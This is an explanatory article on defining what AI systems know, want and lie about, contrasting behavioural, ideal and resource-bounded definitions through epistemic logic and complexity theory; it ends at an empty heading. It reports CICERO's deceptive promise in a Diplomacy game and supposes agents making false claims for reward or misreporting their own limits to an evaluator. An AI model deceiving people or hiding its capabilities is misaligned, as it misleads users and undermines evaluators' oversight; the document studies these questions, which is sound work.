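# Resource-Bounded Definitions of Knowledge, Goals and Deception in AI Systems

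## What are the three ways to define what an AI system knows, wants and lies about?

Resource-bounded definitions of knowledge, goals and deception count only what an AI system can compute within a stated budget of time, memory, reasoning length or money. People who test AI systems describe them in words developed to describe human beings. A tester may report that a language model (a program that reads and continues text, like the one behind a chatbot) knows how to break into a network, wants to avoid shutdown, or lied about its work. Nobody can check such a report until the tester has said what would make it true, and resource-bounded definitions are one way to do that.

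Resource-bounded definitions have two alternatives. A behavioural definition uses only what a system outputs or does in given situations. An ideal definition attributes to a system everything a perfect reasoner could conclude from the system's information.

| | Knowing a fact | Wanting an outcome | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The system answers correctly, or acts on the fact, in the given situations | Its actions tend to bring the outcome about | Its statements regularly cause false beliefs and serve some end other than truth |
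| Ideal | The fact follows from its information | It chooses as a perfect reasoner with that goal would choose | It tries to make a hearer believe something whose falsity follows from its information |
| Resource-bounded | It can compute the fact from its information within the budget | It chooses about as well for that goal as the budget allows | It tries to make a hearer believe something whose falsity it can compute within the budget |

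The behavioural definition of lying follows *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems misled people. On the traditional definition, a liar says something he believes is false and intends the listener to believe it. Park and colleagues wanted a test that would work even if AI systems turn out to have no beliefs or intentions, so they looked for a regular pattern of false beliefs in users that promotes some outcome other than truth. This test defines deception, which is broader than lying because it includes wordless acts such as a feint in a war game. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also leaves out intentions and considers whether a system's signals lead a receiver to form false beliefs and then act in ways that benefit the system.

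Ideal definitions come from formal logic. Most logics of knowledge assume logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. People fall far short of this. For example, Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the resource-bounded approach to knowledge. It measures the information in a body of knowledge relative to a computational budget *C*, and a reasoner with a larger *C* can extract more knowledge from the same material. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, makes limited resources part of the concept of an agent, which pursues goals "under bounded resources" in an environment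 that nobody has fully specified.

How we define one of the three words affects the other two. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Park and colleagues quote, holds that a person desires something when he is inclined to act in ways that would normally bring it about if his beliefs were true. This definition of desire depends on beliefs, and so does the traditional definition of lying. A tester who overestimates what a system knows will therefore misjudge what it wants and when it lies.

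### The factors of 1591

Stalnaker also supplied the example that shows how the three definitions can give different results. Aaronson retells it with two questions, whether 43 × 37 = 1591 and what the prime factors of 1591 are. Most people can confirm the product with a little thought, since 43 × 37 is (40 + 3)(40 − 3), or 1600 − 9. The same people get stuck when asked for the prime factors, even though the two answers have the same content. Stalnaker asks, "Do you know what the prime factors of 1591 are or not?"

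Suppose an agent can do arithmetic but can find factors only by trying the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on). It reaches 37 on the twelfth division, but confirming the product takes only one multiplication.

Under a behavioural definition, the agent counts as knowing the factors of 1591 when asked the first question, but not when asked the second if it gives up early. The definition doesn't settle whether the agent knows them apart from a particular question. We could count the agent as knowing the factors if at least one question brings out the right response, but the first question contains the factors, so the agent only has to check them. Under an ideal definition, the agent knows the factors however it responds to either question, because they follow from the rules of arithmetic, which it has. Under a resource-bounded definition, the agent knows the factors if its budget is twelve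 divisions but not if its budget is five, so the verdict is meaningless without a stated budget.

Suppose the agent is now offered a prize for the factors, has time for only five divisions, and hands in a blank page. A behavioural tester who sees only the page has no sign that the agent wants the prize, though one who watched the five divisions might. Under an ideal definition, the blank page is evidence that the agent doesn't want the prize, because a perfect reasoner who wanted it would have written 37 and 43 at once. Under a resource-bounded definition, the standard is the best that anyone could do in five divisions by this method. A blank page is no worse than that, so it isn't evidence of indifference.

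Suppose instead that the agent writes "1591 is prime", hoping that the judge will pay for that claim. If it regularly makes such claims and they mislead judges to its advantage, it deceives in the behavioural sense. Under an ideal definition it lied, because its own information implies that the claim is false. Under a resource-bounded definition it lied if its budget was twelve divisions but not if its budget was five, although in that case it had no grounds for the claim. Calling it a lie is harsh if the agent had time for twelve divisions but stopped at five, so a resource-bounded definition has to specify whether the standard is what the agent can compute or what it did compute.

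The three definitions differ when working out the truth takes a lot of computation, but in many real cases it takes little. Park and colleagues describe a game of *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances, in which Meta's AI system CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England to defend it. Working out that the promise was false took almost no computation, since the plan was already in CICERO's own messages, so the promise can count as deceptive under all three definitions.

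### Running time, P and NP

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much work it takes to solve problems. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and its running time is the number of steps it takes, written as a function of the input length *n*. The theory mostly deals with how fast the running time grows as *n* increases.

As numbers get longer, the work of factoring them grows much faster than the work of multiplying. To confirm that two 2-digit numbers multiply to a given 4-digit number, the school method needs 4 single-digit multiplications. It needs 100 for two 10-digit numbers and 400 for two 20-digit numbers. Someone who has only the product and tries every possible divisor in turn may have to test up to 100 candidates for a 4-digit number, ten billion for a 20-digit number, and 10²⁰ for a 40-digit number. At a billion candidates a second, the 20-digit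 search takes up to ten seconds and the 40-digit search up to about three thousand years.

The number of steps needed to multiply grows as *n*², a fixed power of the length, so multiplication takes polynomial time. The number of steps in the naive search grows exponentially, multiplying by ten with every two digits added. Theorists generally treat polynomial time as the formal stand-in for "feasible". Aaronson concedes that an exponential algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be faster than a polynomial one taking *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps on any input of practical size. He defends the convention by arguing that such cases are rare, and that the polynomial class stays the same under almost any change in the design of the machine or the encoding of the input. However, the convention applies only to whole families of questions, because a single question, such as finding the factors of 1591, takes a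 fixed number of steps (here, twelve divisions) and has no growth rate.

There are faster methods than trial division, but the best one known for ordinary computers still takes more than polynomial time. A large-scale example of Stalnaker's pair of questions comes from September 2026, when the security engineer Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to factor a 270-digit challenge number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) contains little more than the number and its two 135-digit prime factors. Anyone can check the result with about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop does in an instant. Finding the factors took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), where a GPU-year is the work of one graphics processor running for a year.

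The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, however hard they are to find. Factoring is in NP, and so is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, an example from the theorist Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one much faster than trying every group. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are equal, but most theorists believe they differ.

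A hardness assumption is an unproved claim that no fast algorithm exists for some problem. The best known is P ≠ NP, and most of the encryption on the internet has relied on another, that factoring is hard. Theorists assume such things because they lack the tools to prove them, as Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He named the strong exponential-time hypothesis among the bolder assumptions and thought it unlikely to be disproved soon. In October 2026, an algorithm from OpenAI refuted both that hypothesis and the weaker exponential-time hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables, needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. The new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time, it gives nothing new for problems such as finding the travelling salesman's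 shortest tour, and the results derived from the hypothesis may still be true, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

The cost of an attack can also fall without any assumption failing. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reports that AI agents found two ways to lower the price of attacking an old size of encryption key, while keys twice as long remain secure. So when a tester claims that a system *could not* have worked something out, the claim usually rests on a hardness assumption if it covers every possible method, and it can go out of date if it covers only the methods known today.

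### How a language model spends computation

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, it makes one pass through its network, layer by layer, using the text so far. The number of layers is fixed, so the model has the same number of consecutive steps available whether the next token finishes a nursery rhyme or begins a factor of a 270-digit number. A pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter it uses (parameters are the numbers adjusted in training), plus a number of operations that grows with the length of the text.

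A chain of thought, the working a model writes before its answer, loosens this limit. Each token of working adds another pass, and later passes can read what earlier ones produced. A model can factor 1591 by writing down the remainder on division by 2, then 3, then 5, and so on, until it reaches 37 after about a hundred tokens.

If the equation 1591 = 37 × 43 appeared in a language model's training text, the model may be able to recall it in a single pass, and whoever first wrote it down did the search for the factors. A model that can run code needs only a few tokens to call a factoring program. A budget for a language model therefore has to specify the length of the working, the number of attempts and the tools available.

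### Whose limits

"Within a stated budget" leaves open whose budget it is, and there are at least three candidates.

The speaker is the AI system under test. Its limits determine whether it could have worked out that 1591 is not prime before claiming that it is prime. The table above refers to the speaker throughout.

The hearer is whoever receives the claim. A judge with a calculator and a minute will catch the false claim about 1591, but the same claim about a 270-digit number may go undetected for years. Work on games often places the limit on the hearer. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) models deception as choosing moves over many rounds that exploit an opponent's learning rule. The speaker doesn't have to say anything false, and an opponent who learned by a different rule might give it nothing to exploit.

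*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) places the limit on the evaluator, the person or program that runs the test with a finite number of questions and a finite amount of computing power. It defines a system as knowing a domain, such as arithmetic, if the number of independent outputs the system can give grows without bound as the domain grows while its mechanism stays fixed. No evaluator can observe unbounded growth, so the paper treats the underlying measure as an ideal that real interrogators approximate. On this view, there is a fact about what the system knows "even if no finite interrogator reaches it".

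These limits can differ greatly within a single test. An evaluator with very little computing power can confirm the factors of a long number when a system produces them. But if the system writes that it cannot find them, the evaluator has no comparable check and may be unable to tell an honest report of the system's limits from a false one.

### Why an evaluator has to choose

Suppose a developer wants to know, before releasing a model, whether it knows how to exploit a particular software flaw. An evaluator asks the model fifty times, allows two thousand tokens of working each time, and gets no exploit. Under a behavioural definition, the model does not know how to exploit the flaw, at least in those fifty situations. Under an ideal definition, it does know, if the exploit follows from the program's source code and the model has been given that code. Under a resource-bounded definition,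 the evaluator can report that the model showed no such knowledge at two thousand tokens. A customer who pays for two million tokens learns little from that result about their own case.

The evaluator cannot stay neutral by leaving "know" undefined. The fifty questions and the token limit already set a budget, and a reader who sees only "the model does not know" will supply his own definition, which may well differ from the developer's.

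## Why do logics of knowledge credit agents with every consequence of what they know?

Logical omniscience in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, is a by-product of a simple account of knowledge that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave in 1962.

### Knowing as ruling out possibilities

In Hintikka's account, an agent knows a sentence if it is true in every possible world, meaning every way the world could be as far as the agent can tell. Suppose a player draws a card from an ordinary pack and sees only that it is red. Twenty-six worlds remain, one for each red card. The player knows that the card is not a spade, because that is true in all twenty-six, but doesn't know that it is a heart, because that is true in only thirteen.

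Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, give the formal version. An agent's local state is the information it has, and the agent cannot tell two states of the world apart if its local state is the same in both. With *K*φ standing for "the agent knows φ", the truth clause is:

- *K*φ is true at a state *s* if and only if φ is true at every state *t* that the agent cannot tell apart from *s*.

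It follows that knowledge is closed under implication: an agent that knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, also knows ψ. If the agent knows both at a state *s*, then φ and the implication are true at every state it cannot tell apart from *s*. ψ is therefore true at all of those states too, so the agent knows ψ.

The agent also knows every valid formula, meaning one that is true at all states of all models. Such a formula is true at every state the agent considers possible, which is all the clause requires for knowledge.

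These two principles produce logical omniscience. If an agent knows the premises of a thousand-line proof, it also knows every later line, including the conclusion, because each is either valid or follows from earlier lines by an implication. The length of the proof makes no difference, because the clause for *K* depends only on what is true at which states, not on the work needed to find it out. If every state obeys the laws of arithmetic, the agent also knows the factors of 1591 and of every other number.

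Logicians can change other properties of knowledge, such as whether agents know what they don't know, by changing which states an agent can tell apart. Agents would still know every consequence of what they know, because neither proof depends on which states those are. Halpern and Pucella conclude that the account suits only "ideal knowers".

An ideal knower is good enough for many purposes, but Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, list fields where it isn't. Security researchers want to reason about an attacker who cannot factor a large number. In some computer networks, the best possible action depends on knowledge that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute unless P = NP, so programming the computers to act on what they "know" is not practical.

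### Two programs that decline to play chess

The AI researcher Kurt Konolige opens *Belief and Incompleteness* with a conversation between two chess programs that are about to play each other. The first asks whether the second knows the rules of chess, and it does. The first reasons that the second must therefore know whether White has a forced win. The second agrees, and they conclude that there is no reason to play.

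Chess is a finite game, so its rules determine whether White has a forced win, but no foreseeable computer could search the whole tree of moves to find out. Because both programs assume logical omniscience, the first wrongly concludes that the second knows the answer, and the second wrongly concludes the same about itself. The second error is perhaps more worrying, because a program with such a self-model will sincerely claim to know an answer that it could never produce.

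Konolige's 1984 thesis, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, addresses this problem by representing an agent as a set of sentences and a set of inference rules that may be incomplete. The agent believes what its rules can derive from those sentences. A program whose inference rules cover only short sequences of moves can therefore know the rules of chess without having any belief about a forced win.

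### Implicit and explicit knowledge

Hintikka had mentioned another solution, which he did not favour, of reading *K* as what follows from an agent's knowledge rather than as the knowledge itself. *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) traces a long line of work to this suggestion. That work began with *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984), which kept the omniscient operator under the name "implicit belief" and introduced a separate logic for "explicit belief", the beliefs an agent actually has. Others extended the distinction to knowledge. We can then say that the second chess program implicitly knows whether White has a forced win but does not know this explicitly.

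Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* that an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Their logic gives each state a set of formulas that the agent is aware of, and the agent explicitly knows φ if *K*φ is true and φ is in the set. Someone who has never heard of prime numbers implicitly knows that 7 is prime but doesn't explicitly know it.

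But awareness in this everyday sense does little to exclude knowledge that is hard to compute. If an agent is aware of every sentence built from concepts it has, then an agent with the concepts of arithmetic is aware of every sentence of arithmetic, so it explicitly knows the factors of every number. To model an agent that understands multiplication but cannot factor, the modeller has to remove particular sentences by hand from the set of sentences the agent is aware of, and the logic does not specify which ones.

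Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi gave a computational answer in 1994, which they called algorithmic knowledge. Each agent has a knowledge algorithm, which takes a formula and the agent's local state, always halts, and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". "Yes" means that the algorithm has determined that the agent knows the formula, "No" that it has determined that the agent does not, and "?" that it could not determine which. With *X*φ for "the agent explicitly knows φ", the clause is:

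- *X*φ is true at a state *s* if and only if the agent's algorithm returns "Yes" for φ and the agent's local state at *s*.

The clause for *K* is unchanged. An agent can now explicitly know φ and explicitly know that φ implies ψ without explicitly knowing ψ, because the algorithm need not return "Yes" for ψ even when it returns "Yes" for the other two.

The definition so far also allows the algorithm to be wrong. A knowledge algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only when *K*φ is true and "No" only when *K*φ is false; it may return "?" in either case. For example, an algorithm that stops trial division after five primes can return "?" when asked whether 1591 is composite and still be sound, even though the agent implicitly knows the answer. An algorithm that always returned "Yes" would be unsound and would give its agent explicit "knowledge" of falsehoods. In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*,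 Pucella concedes that without soundness, "belief" is arguably the right word.

### An eavesdropper with a ciphertext

The two kinds of knowledge differ most clearly in cryptography. Suppose Alice scrambles a message *m* with Bob's public key, which anyone may have, and sends him the resulting ciphertext. Only the matching private key will unscramble it. Eve intercepts the ciphertext and has the public key but not the private one. The encryption scheme uses no randomness.

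Eve implicitly knows what the message says. Unscrambling always gives back the original, so two different messages cannot produce the same ciphertext under the same key. Only *m* is consistent with what Eve has seen, so "the message is *m*" is true in every world she considers possible. A perfect reasoner in her place would find *m* by scrambling candidate messages until one produced the ciphertext.

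Eve's explicit knowledge depends on her algorithm. Security researchers often assume an adversary that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in 1983, who can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys she holds but cannot break encryption. Pucella writes this adversary's powers as deduction rules. If Eve receives something, she has it. If she has a ciphertext and the matching private key, she has the contents. If she has two messages joined together, she has each of them. The algorithm searches for a derivation of "Eve has *m*" from what she has intercepted. If she has only the ciphertext, it finds none, so she does not explicitly know the message.

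Suppose Eve also intercepts Bob's private key, encrypted with a second public key. She then intercepts the private key that matches this second public key, which somebody sent unencrypted. The algorithm uses the unencrypted key to decrypt Bob's private key, then uses Bob's private key to decrypt *m*. It returns "Yes", and Eve explicitly knows the message. Under an ideal definition, nothing has leaked, because she knew the message from the start.

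Alice needs both operators to state her goal for the system. In *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, Halpern and Pucella (2012) use implicit knowledge for what the honest parties can conclude about the protocol and algorithmic knowledge for what the adversary can compute. In these terms, Alice wants implicit knowledge that Eve lacks explicit, algorithmic knowledge of the message.

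An analysis of what Eve knows is only as good as the algorithm the analyst gives her. Halpern and Pucella show this with a contrived protocol, which they call Duck-Duck-Goose, in which an agent sends out the bits of its own secret key one at a time, so anyone listening ends up with the key. The Dolev–Yao rules do not cover what the bits mean, so an analyst who relies on them cannot conclude that the adversary knows the key. Halpern and Pucella therefore give the adversary an algorithm that checks for this behaviour. Other algorithms can let her try factoring or guess keys. While an ideal definition overestimates an attacker, a computational one can underestimate her if the analyst thinks of too few methods.

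Algorithms that guess are sometimes wrong. Halpern and Pucella show that a "Yes" from even a highly reliable algorithm need not make a fact highly probable, because its probability after the answer also depends on how probable it was beforehand. Suppose an algorithm always recognises a correct key and wrongly accepts one incorrect key in a hundred. If one candidate in a thousand is correct, then among a thousand candidates it accepts the correct one and about ten others, so a "Yes" is right only about one time in eleven. Halpern and Pucella therefore treat the answer as evidence for the fact, not proof of it.

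### Choosing among the repairs

Halpern and Pucella compare algorithmic knowledge with three other ways of avoiding omniscience: the awareness approach, the syntactic approach and the impossible-worlds approach. The syntactic approach lists the sentences that the agent knows. In Konolige's model, which is one version of this approach, inference rules generate the list. The impossible-worlds approach lets the agent consider worlds in which the laws of logic can fail. A valid formula may be false in such a world, so the agent need not know it.

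| Approach | The agent explicitly knows φ if | What the modeller must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | φ is on the agent's list | The list |
| Awareness | φ is true in every world it considers possible, and it is aware of φ | The awareness set |
| Algorithmic | Its algorithm returns "Yes" for φ | The algorithm |
| Impossible worlds | φ is true in every world it considers possible, including impossible ones | The impossible worlds |

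In one sense, all four approaches can describe the same agents. For any finite set of sentences, even an incoherent one, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. The proofs are almost trivial. For example, we can put the sentences on the list, or have the algorithm return "Yes" to them and to nothing else. But because the approaches allow any such agent, no principle about knowledge holds in all of these models apart from the laws of ordinary propositional logic, so the approaches predict nothing about agents in general.

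For the awareness approach, the equivalence holds only if an agent can consider no world possible, so that every sentence is trivially true in all of its worlds. If the agent must consider at least one genuinely possible world, an awareness model cannot represent someone who knows both a sentence and its negation.

The restriction matters once the model includes probabilities, because a sentence can have positive probability only if it is true in at least one world. Suppose Alice thinks there is a one in three chance that some large number is prime. In an awareness model where every world obeys arithmetic, the number is prime in all of them or in none, so its probability of being prime is 1 or 0. An impossible-worlds model can contain worlds of both kinds and divide the probability between them. The only remaining constraint on a sentence's probability is that it lies between 0 and 1.

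Halpern and Pucella therefore recommend choosing by the source of the agent's ignorance. They suggest awareness for an agent that lacks a concept, and algorithmic knowledge for one that lacks computing power, provided the modeller knows its algorithm. If Alice has no idea how Eve attacks ciphertexts and cares only whether Eve has succeeded, a model that names an algorithm requires detail Alice cannot supply, so an awareness set or a list works better. They prefer impossible worlds for Alice's uncertainty about whether the large number is prime, because algorithmic knowledge would change "knows that it is prime" to "knows that it is prime as tested by this algorithm".

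They also sketch where the impossible worlds could come from. If Alice cares about *k* numbers, the model starts with 2*ᵏ* worlds, one for every combination of prime and composite. All but one are impossible. A simple test then discards the worlds that are clearly wrong, such as one in which 3 is composite, but it could not decide about 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1. Giving the test more resources removes more worlds, so the agent's budget is an explicit part of the model. Algorithmic knowledge as it stands does not include a budget, because it requires only that a knowledge algorithm eventually halt, even if that takes a thousand years.

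### Knowledge within easy reach

Philosophers also object that permissive models deny agents knowledge they plainly have. An adult who is asked whether 7,316 is even has probably never thought about the number, but she answers at once, and if she had to divide 7,316 leaflets equally between two people, she would expect none left over. On Stalnaker's view of belief as a disposition to act, she believed that 7,316 is even before anyone asked. Yet a list of the sentences she knows can omit this one, and her knowledge algorithm can return "?" and still count as sound, as would an algorithm that never returns "Yes".

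Requiring only that agents know every trivial consequence of what they know still makes them logically omniscient, because long proofs consist of trivial steps. An agent that knows the axioms would know whatever follows in one step, then whatever follows from that in one more, and so on until it knew every consequence of the axioms. A satisfactory rule has to count the total work across all the steps.

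Klassen and colleagues measure reasoning effort with numbered levels of belief. A sentence is in level *k* if confirming it takes at most *k* units of effort, where a unit is one split into cases. Suppose an agent's information is that the disk is full if the backup ran, and that the disk is full if the backup did not run. "The disk is full" is not in level 0, because neither statement implies it alone. It is in level 1, because it follows both from assuming that the backup ran and from assuming that it did not. Each case can be split again, so *k* units allow up to 2*ᵏ* cases, and the higher levels soon require a lot of computation.

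On the easy-access view, an agent knows φ if its algorithm would correctly answer "Yes" within a small threshold, perhaps a few seconds, that varies with the context. The woman with the leaflets knows that 7,316 is even, but not whether some five-digit number is prime if she would need an hour with pencil and paper to find out. The view does not make agents omniscient, because confirming several facts can take longer than confirming one. Suppose the threshold is three seconds and she needs two seconds to confirm each of two facts. She knows each fact, but confirming that both are true may take her four seconds or more, so she may not know the conjunction. Some will find that hard to accept, though it seems easier to accept than omniscience.

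Time also has an advantage over proof length as a measure of what is trivial for an agent. The proof that 1591 is composite is short but takes a search to find. Conversely, someone who memorised a deep theorem at school can state it instantly without being able to prove it.

### Fragmentation

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) give a rival answer, that the same information can be available for one purpose but not for another. Two people who can both spell "dreamt" are trying to find a six-letter English word ending in MT. One finds it and the other is stuck. The information is available to the stuck solver when she writes an essay, and would be if someone asked her whether "dreamt" ends in MT, but it isn't available for this task.

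Elga and Rayo want a theory of rational choice for such people. In their main example, Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a logic problem within seconds, and the answer is on a note that Watson can read with a tiny effort. Reading the note is obviously sensible, but standard decision theory implies otherwise. It assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so Watson would already be certain of the solution and gain nothing from the note.

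We also cannot just require Watson to respect obvious entailments, meaning that he is never more confident of a sentence than of something it obviously entails. If A obviously entails B and B obviously entails C, he cannot be more confident of A than of B, or of B than of C. He therefore cannot be more confident of A than of C, even if A does not obviously entail C. The same reasoning applies to longer chains.

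Their solution gives one person several sets of probabilities, each for a different choice situation. Each set is coherent, but it has to respect the obvious logical relations only among the sentences the person is attending to in that situation. A competent reasoner has each obvious entailment available in some situation, but does not have them all available at once.

Thinking then consists of moving attention. Suppose Watson can pay £5 for a bet that returns £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but at first sight he thinks it might well be true. He attends to one small part, works out when that part is true, keeps the result, and moves to the next. At the end he gives the sentence probability 0 and declines the bet. The theory can assess the decision to think it over by its expected benefit, like any other choice.

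The model's requirements are still demanding. As Elga and Rayo acknowledge, a card player who is attending only to "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart" must assign a probability of exactly 16/52 to "the card is an ace or a heart", and many reasonable players wouldn't get that right without pausing.

Schwarz raises a more basic objection to fragmentation in *Logical omniscience*. When he makes a chess move that allows checkmate in two, he knows every fact that someone could use to explain the mistake, including where the opponent's bishop can go, but he has not put these facts together. Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that explains why a typical player can combine two or three of the relevant facts but not seven or eight, though fragmentation seems to describe the failure itself. Information can also be hard to retrieve because it is badly indexed or in the wrong format.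 *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* likewise separates divided beliefs from a different account of limited access to information. Schwarz also objects to impossible worlds, since it is hard to say which impossible situation he had in mind when he thought the move was safe.

His objection favours definitions that count computation. Combining eight facts takes more work than combining two, so it is more likely to exhaust a budget, whereas we have to draw the division into fragments separately for each case. But a budget doesn't explain everything, since both crossword solvers may have the same time and vocabulary and still differ in how they search.

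### Ascribing beliefs to a limited reasoner

All of these models assume that the theorist already knows the agent's list, algorithm or fragments. Konolige's first chess program lacked this knowledge and had to work out what another program believed. One common method is to treat the other agent as perfectly rational at first, then adjust for its limits. In *Belief and bounded rationality*, Jago (2006) argues that this downward revision "is no easy task" and that several accounts that depend on it are unsatisfactory.

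In *Reasoning about other agents' beliefs under bounded resources*, Alechina, Logan and colleagues built a formal model of agents with limited resources that reason about one another's beliefs. The main result in this line of work is that when agents have bounded computing power and memory, nothing guarantees that one will ascribe the right beliefs to another, however long they both reason.

When an agent's memory is limited, waiting may not help an observer work out what it believes. Suppose an agent can hold only two facts and starts with *p* and *q*. One rule derives *r* from *p*, another derives *s* from *q*, and each new fact overwrites an old one. If the agent derives *r* first and overwrites *q*, it can never derive *s* and is left with *p* and *r*. If it derives *s* first and overwrites *p*, it is left with *q* and *s*. An observer who knows the starting facts, both rules and the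 size of the memory still cannot tell what the agent believes, however long it has been running. With unlimited memory, the agent would eventually hold all four facts, so an observer who waited long enough would be right to credit it with all of them.

The solution is to ascribe a reasoning strategy as well, in the form of an order of preference among formulas. An observer who knows the other agent's strategy will ascribe the right beliefs in the limit. Konolige's first program would therefore need to know which moves the second program examines first and which positions it forgets, as well as its rules and budget.

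## Is knowing something the same as being able to compute it quickly?

Halpern, Moses and Vardi set no time limit on their knowledge algorithms. Aaronson does, proposing that to know something is to have a fast algorithm for answering a whole family of questions. We already use "know" this way when we ask whether someone knows Spanish. A person who does can understand a practically endless supply of new sentences at the speed of conversation.

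Mathematicians use a similar standard when they talk about known primes. In 2011, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" also describes exactly one prime, but nobody would accept it as a new record. Aaronson argues that this is because we have an algorithm that writes out the digits of the first number in a number of steps proportional to its length, but no similarly fast algorithm that provably finds the second. If someone proves Cramér's conjecture, which says that the gaps between primes are small, the second number will also count as known by this test, even if nobody has computed its digits.

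### Cobham's axioms

A definition based on algorithms might seem to bring back logical omniscience. An agent that can compute *f* and *g* quickly can presumably compute *f* + *g* quickly and apply *f* to the output of *g*. If we keep adding such abilities, we might end up with an agent that can compute everything quickly.

Axioms that Alan Cobham published in 1965 show that this need not happen. They describe the "efficiently computable" functions from whole numbers to whole numbers without mentioning machines or running times. In Aaronson's version, with |*x*| for the number of binary digits (bits) in *x*, they are:

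- **Simple functions.** Every constant function is efficiently computable, and so is every function that is nonzero for only finitely many inputs.
- **Pairing.** If *f* and *g* are efficiently computable, so is the function that returns both results as a pair.
- **Composition.** If *f* and *g* are efficiently computable, so is *f*(*g*(*x*)).
- **Basic operations.** Addition, multiplication, finding |*x*|, taking a pair apart, and reading or flipping one bit of *x* are efficiently computable. So is the "smash" function, 2 to the power |*x*|².
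- **Bounded recursion.** Suppose *f* is efficiently computable and *f*(*x*) is never longer than *x*. Then it is efficiently computable to start with *x* and apply *f* once for each time *k* can be halved, rounding down, before reaching 1.

The running time comes from bounded recursion, which applies *f* about as many times as *k* has bits. If *k* is 8, it applies *f* three times, because 8 halves to 4, 2 and 1. The smash function provides long values of *k*. From a 10-bit input, it produces a 101-bit number, which lets the recursion run for 100 steps. Smashing that number with itself allows 10,201 steps.

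Any one formula uses the smash function a fixed number of times, so the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. It can't grow faster because the axioms leave out exponentiation and don't allow *f* to lengthen its input during a recursion. Writing down *xʸ* can take exponentially many digits, and a function that doubled the length at every step would soon produce numbers too long to write down.

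The smallest class of functions that satisfies the axioms is exactly the class of functions computable in polynomial time. Aaronson admits that the smash function and the length restriction can look like hidden ways of building polynomial time into the axioms, but logicians have since characterised the same class without them.

An agent can therefore have every ability that follows from the axioms and still be unable to do many things. One is perfect play in chess on an *n* × *n* board, which theorists have proved takes more than polynomial time. Factoring is another only if the usual hardness assumption is true. Aaronson points out that the axioms leave out almost all functions on the whole numbers, because there are uncountably many such functions and the axioms generate only countably many. This argument is weaker, because it applies equally to everything a computer could compute in unlimited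 time.

Aaronson's slogan for this approach is "fight omniscience with infinity". The approach explains Stalnaker's example of 1591 by placing the two questions in different families. Most people know a fast algorithm for multiplication questions, such as "Is 1591 = 43 × 37?", but not for factoring questions, such as "What are the prime factors of 1591?"

### Objections to the proposal

One of three objections Aaronson raises to his own proposal is that it leaves no room for learning. An agent that already knows how to compute every function in Cobham's class can never learn a new fast algorithm, yet people do. For example, there is a polynomial-time test for whether a number is prime, but it is sophisticated and most people have never heard of it. Aaronson replies that someone can have a latent ability without knowing it, either because he lacks a suitable algorithm or because he has one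 and doesn't realise what it computes. A full account would then have to explain knowledge of algorithms, where the problem of omniscience could come up again. He still counts this as progress, because it fully explains why nobody knows a fast method when none exists.

Another objection is that a single question belongs to many families. For example, the question of whether 432,150 is composite (not prime) belongs to the family "is this large number composite?", which is hard for people, and to the family "is this large number ending in 0 composite?", which is trivial. Aaronson suggests that an agent knows the answer if it has a fast algorithm for some family that includes the question and recognises that the question belongs to that family.

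Stalnaker's own example has the same problem. Someone who notices that 1591 is a difference of two squares, 40² − 3², can factor it faster than someone who tries the primes in order. So whether people know the factors of 1591 depends on what they notice, and noticing is also a computation that needs a budget.

The last objection concerns single questions and finite families. Working out perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, but that number is a constant, so it counts as polynomial. Cobham's axioms therefore imply that anyone who knows the rules can play perfectly. Aaronson replies, as he does for running times like *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, that such cases are rare, so we can trust conclusions about growth rates until someone shows otherwise. This rule of thumb is reasonable for theorists, who care about whole families of problems, but it helps an evaluator much less because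 every test contains finitely many questions.

Aaronson concludes that complexity theory has "not yet come close" to solving the problem of logical omniscience, and says he has no idea whether a satisfying account is possible. He claims to have solved only a limiting case, in which the questions grow without bound, and compares this to physicists who understand gravitational entropy only in extreme cases such as black holes.

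### Lookup tables and waterfalls

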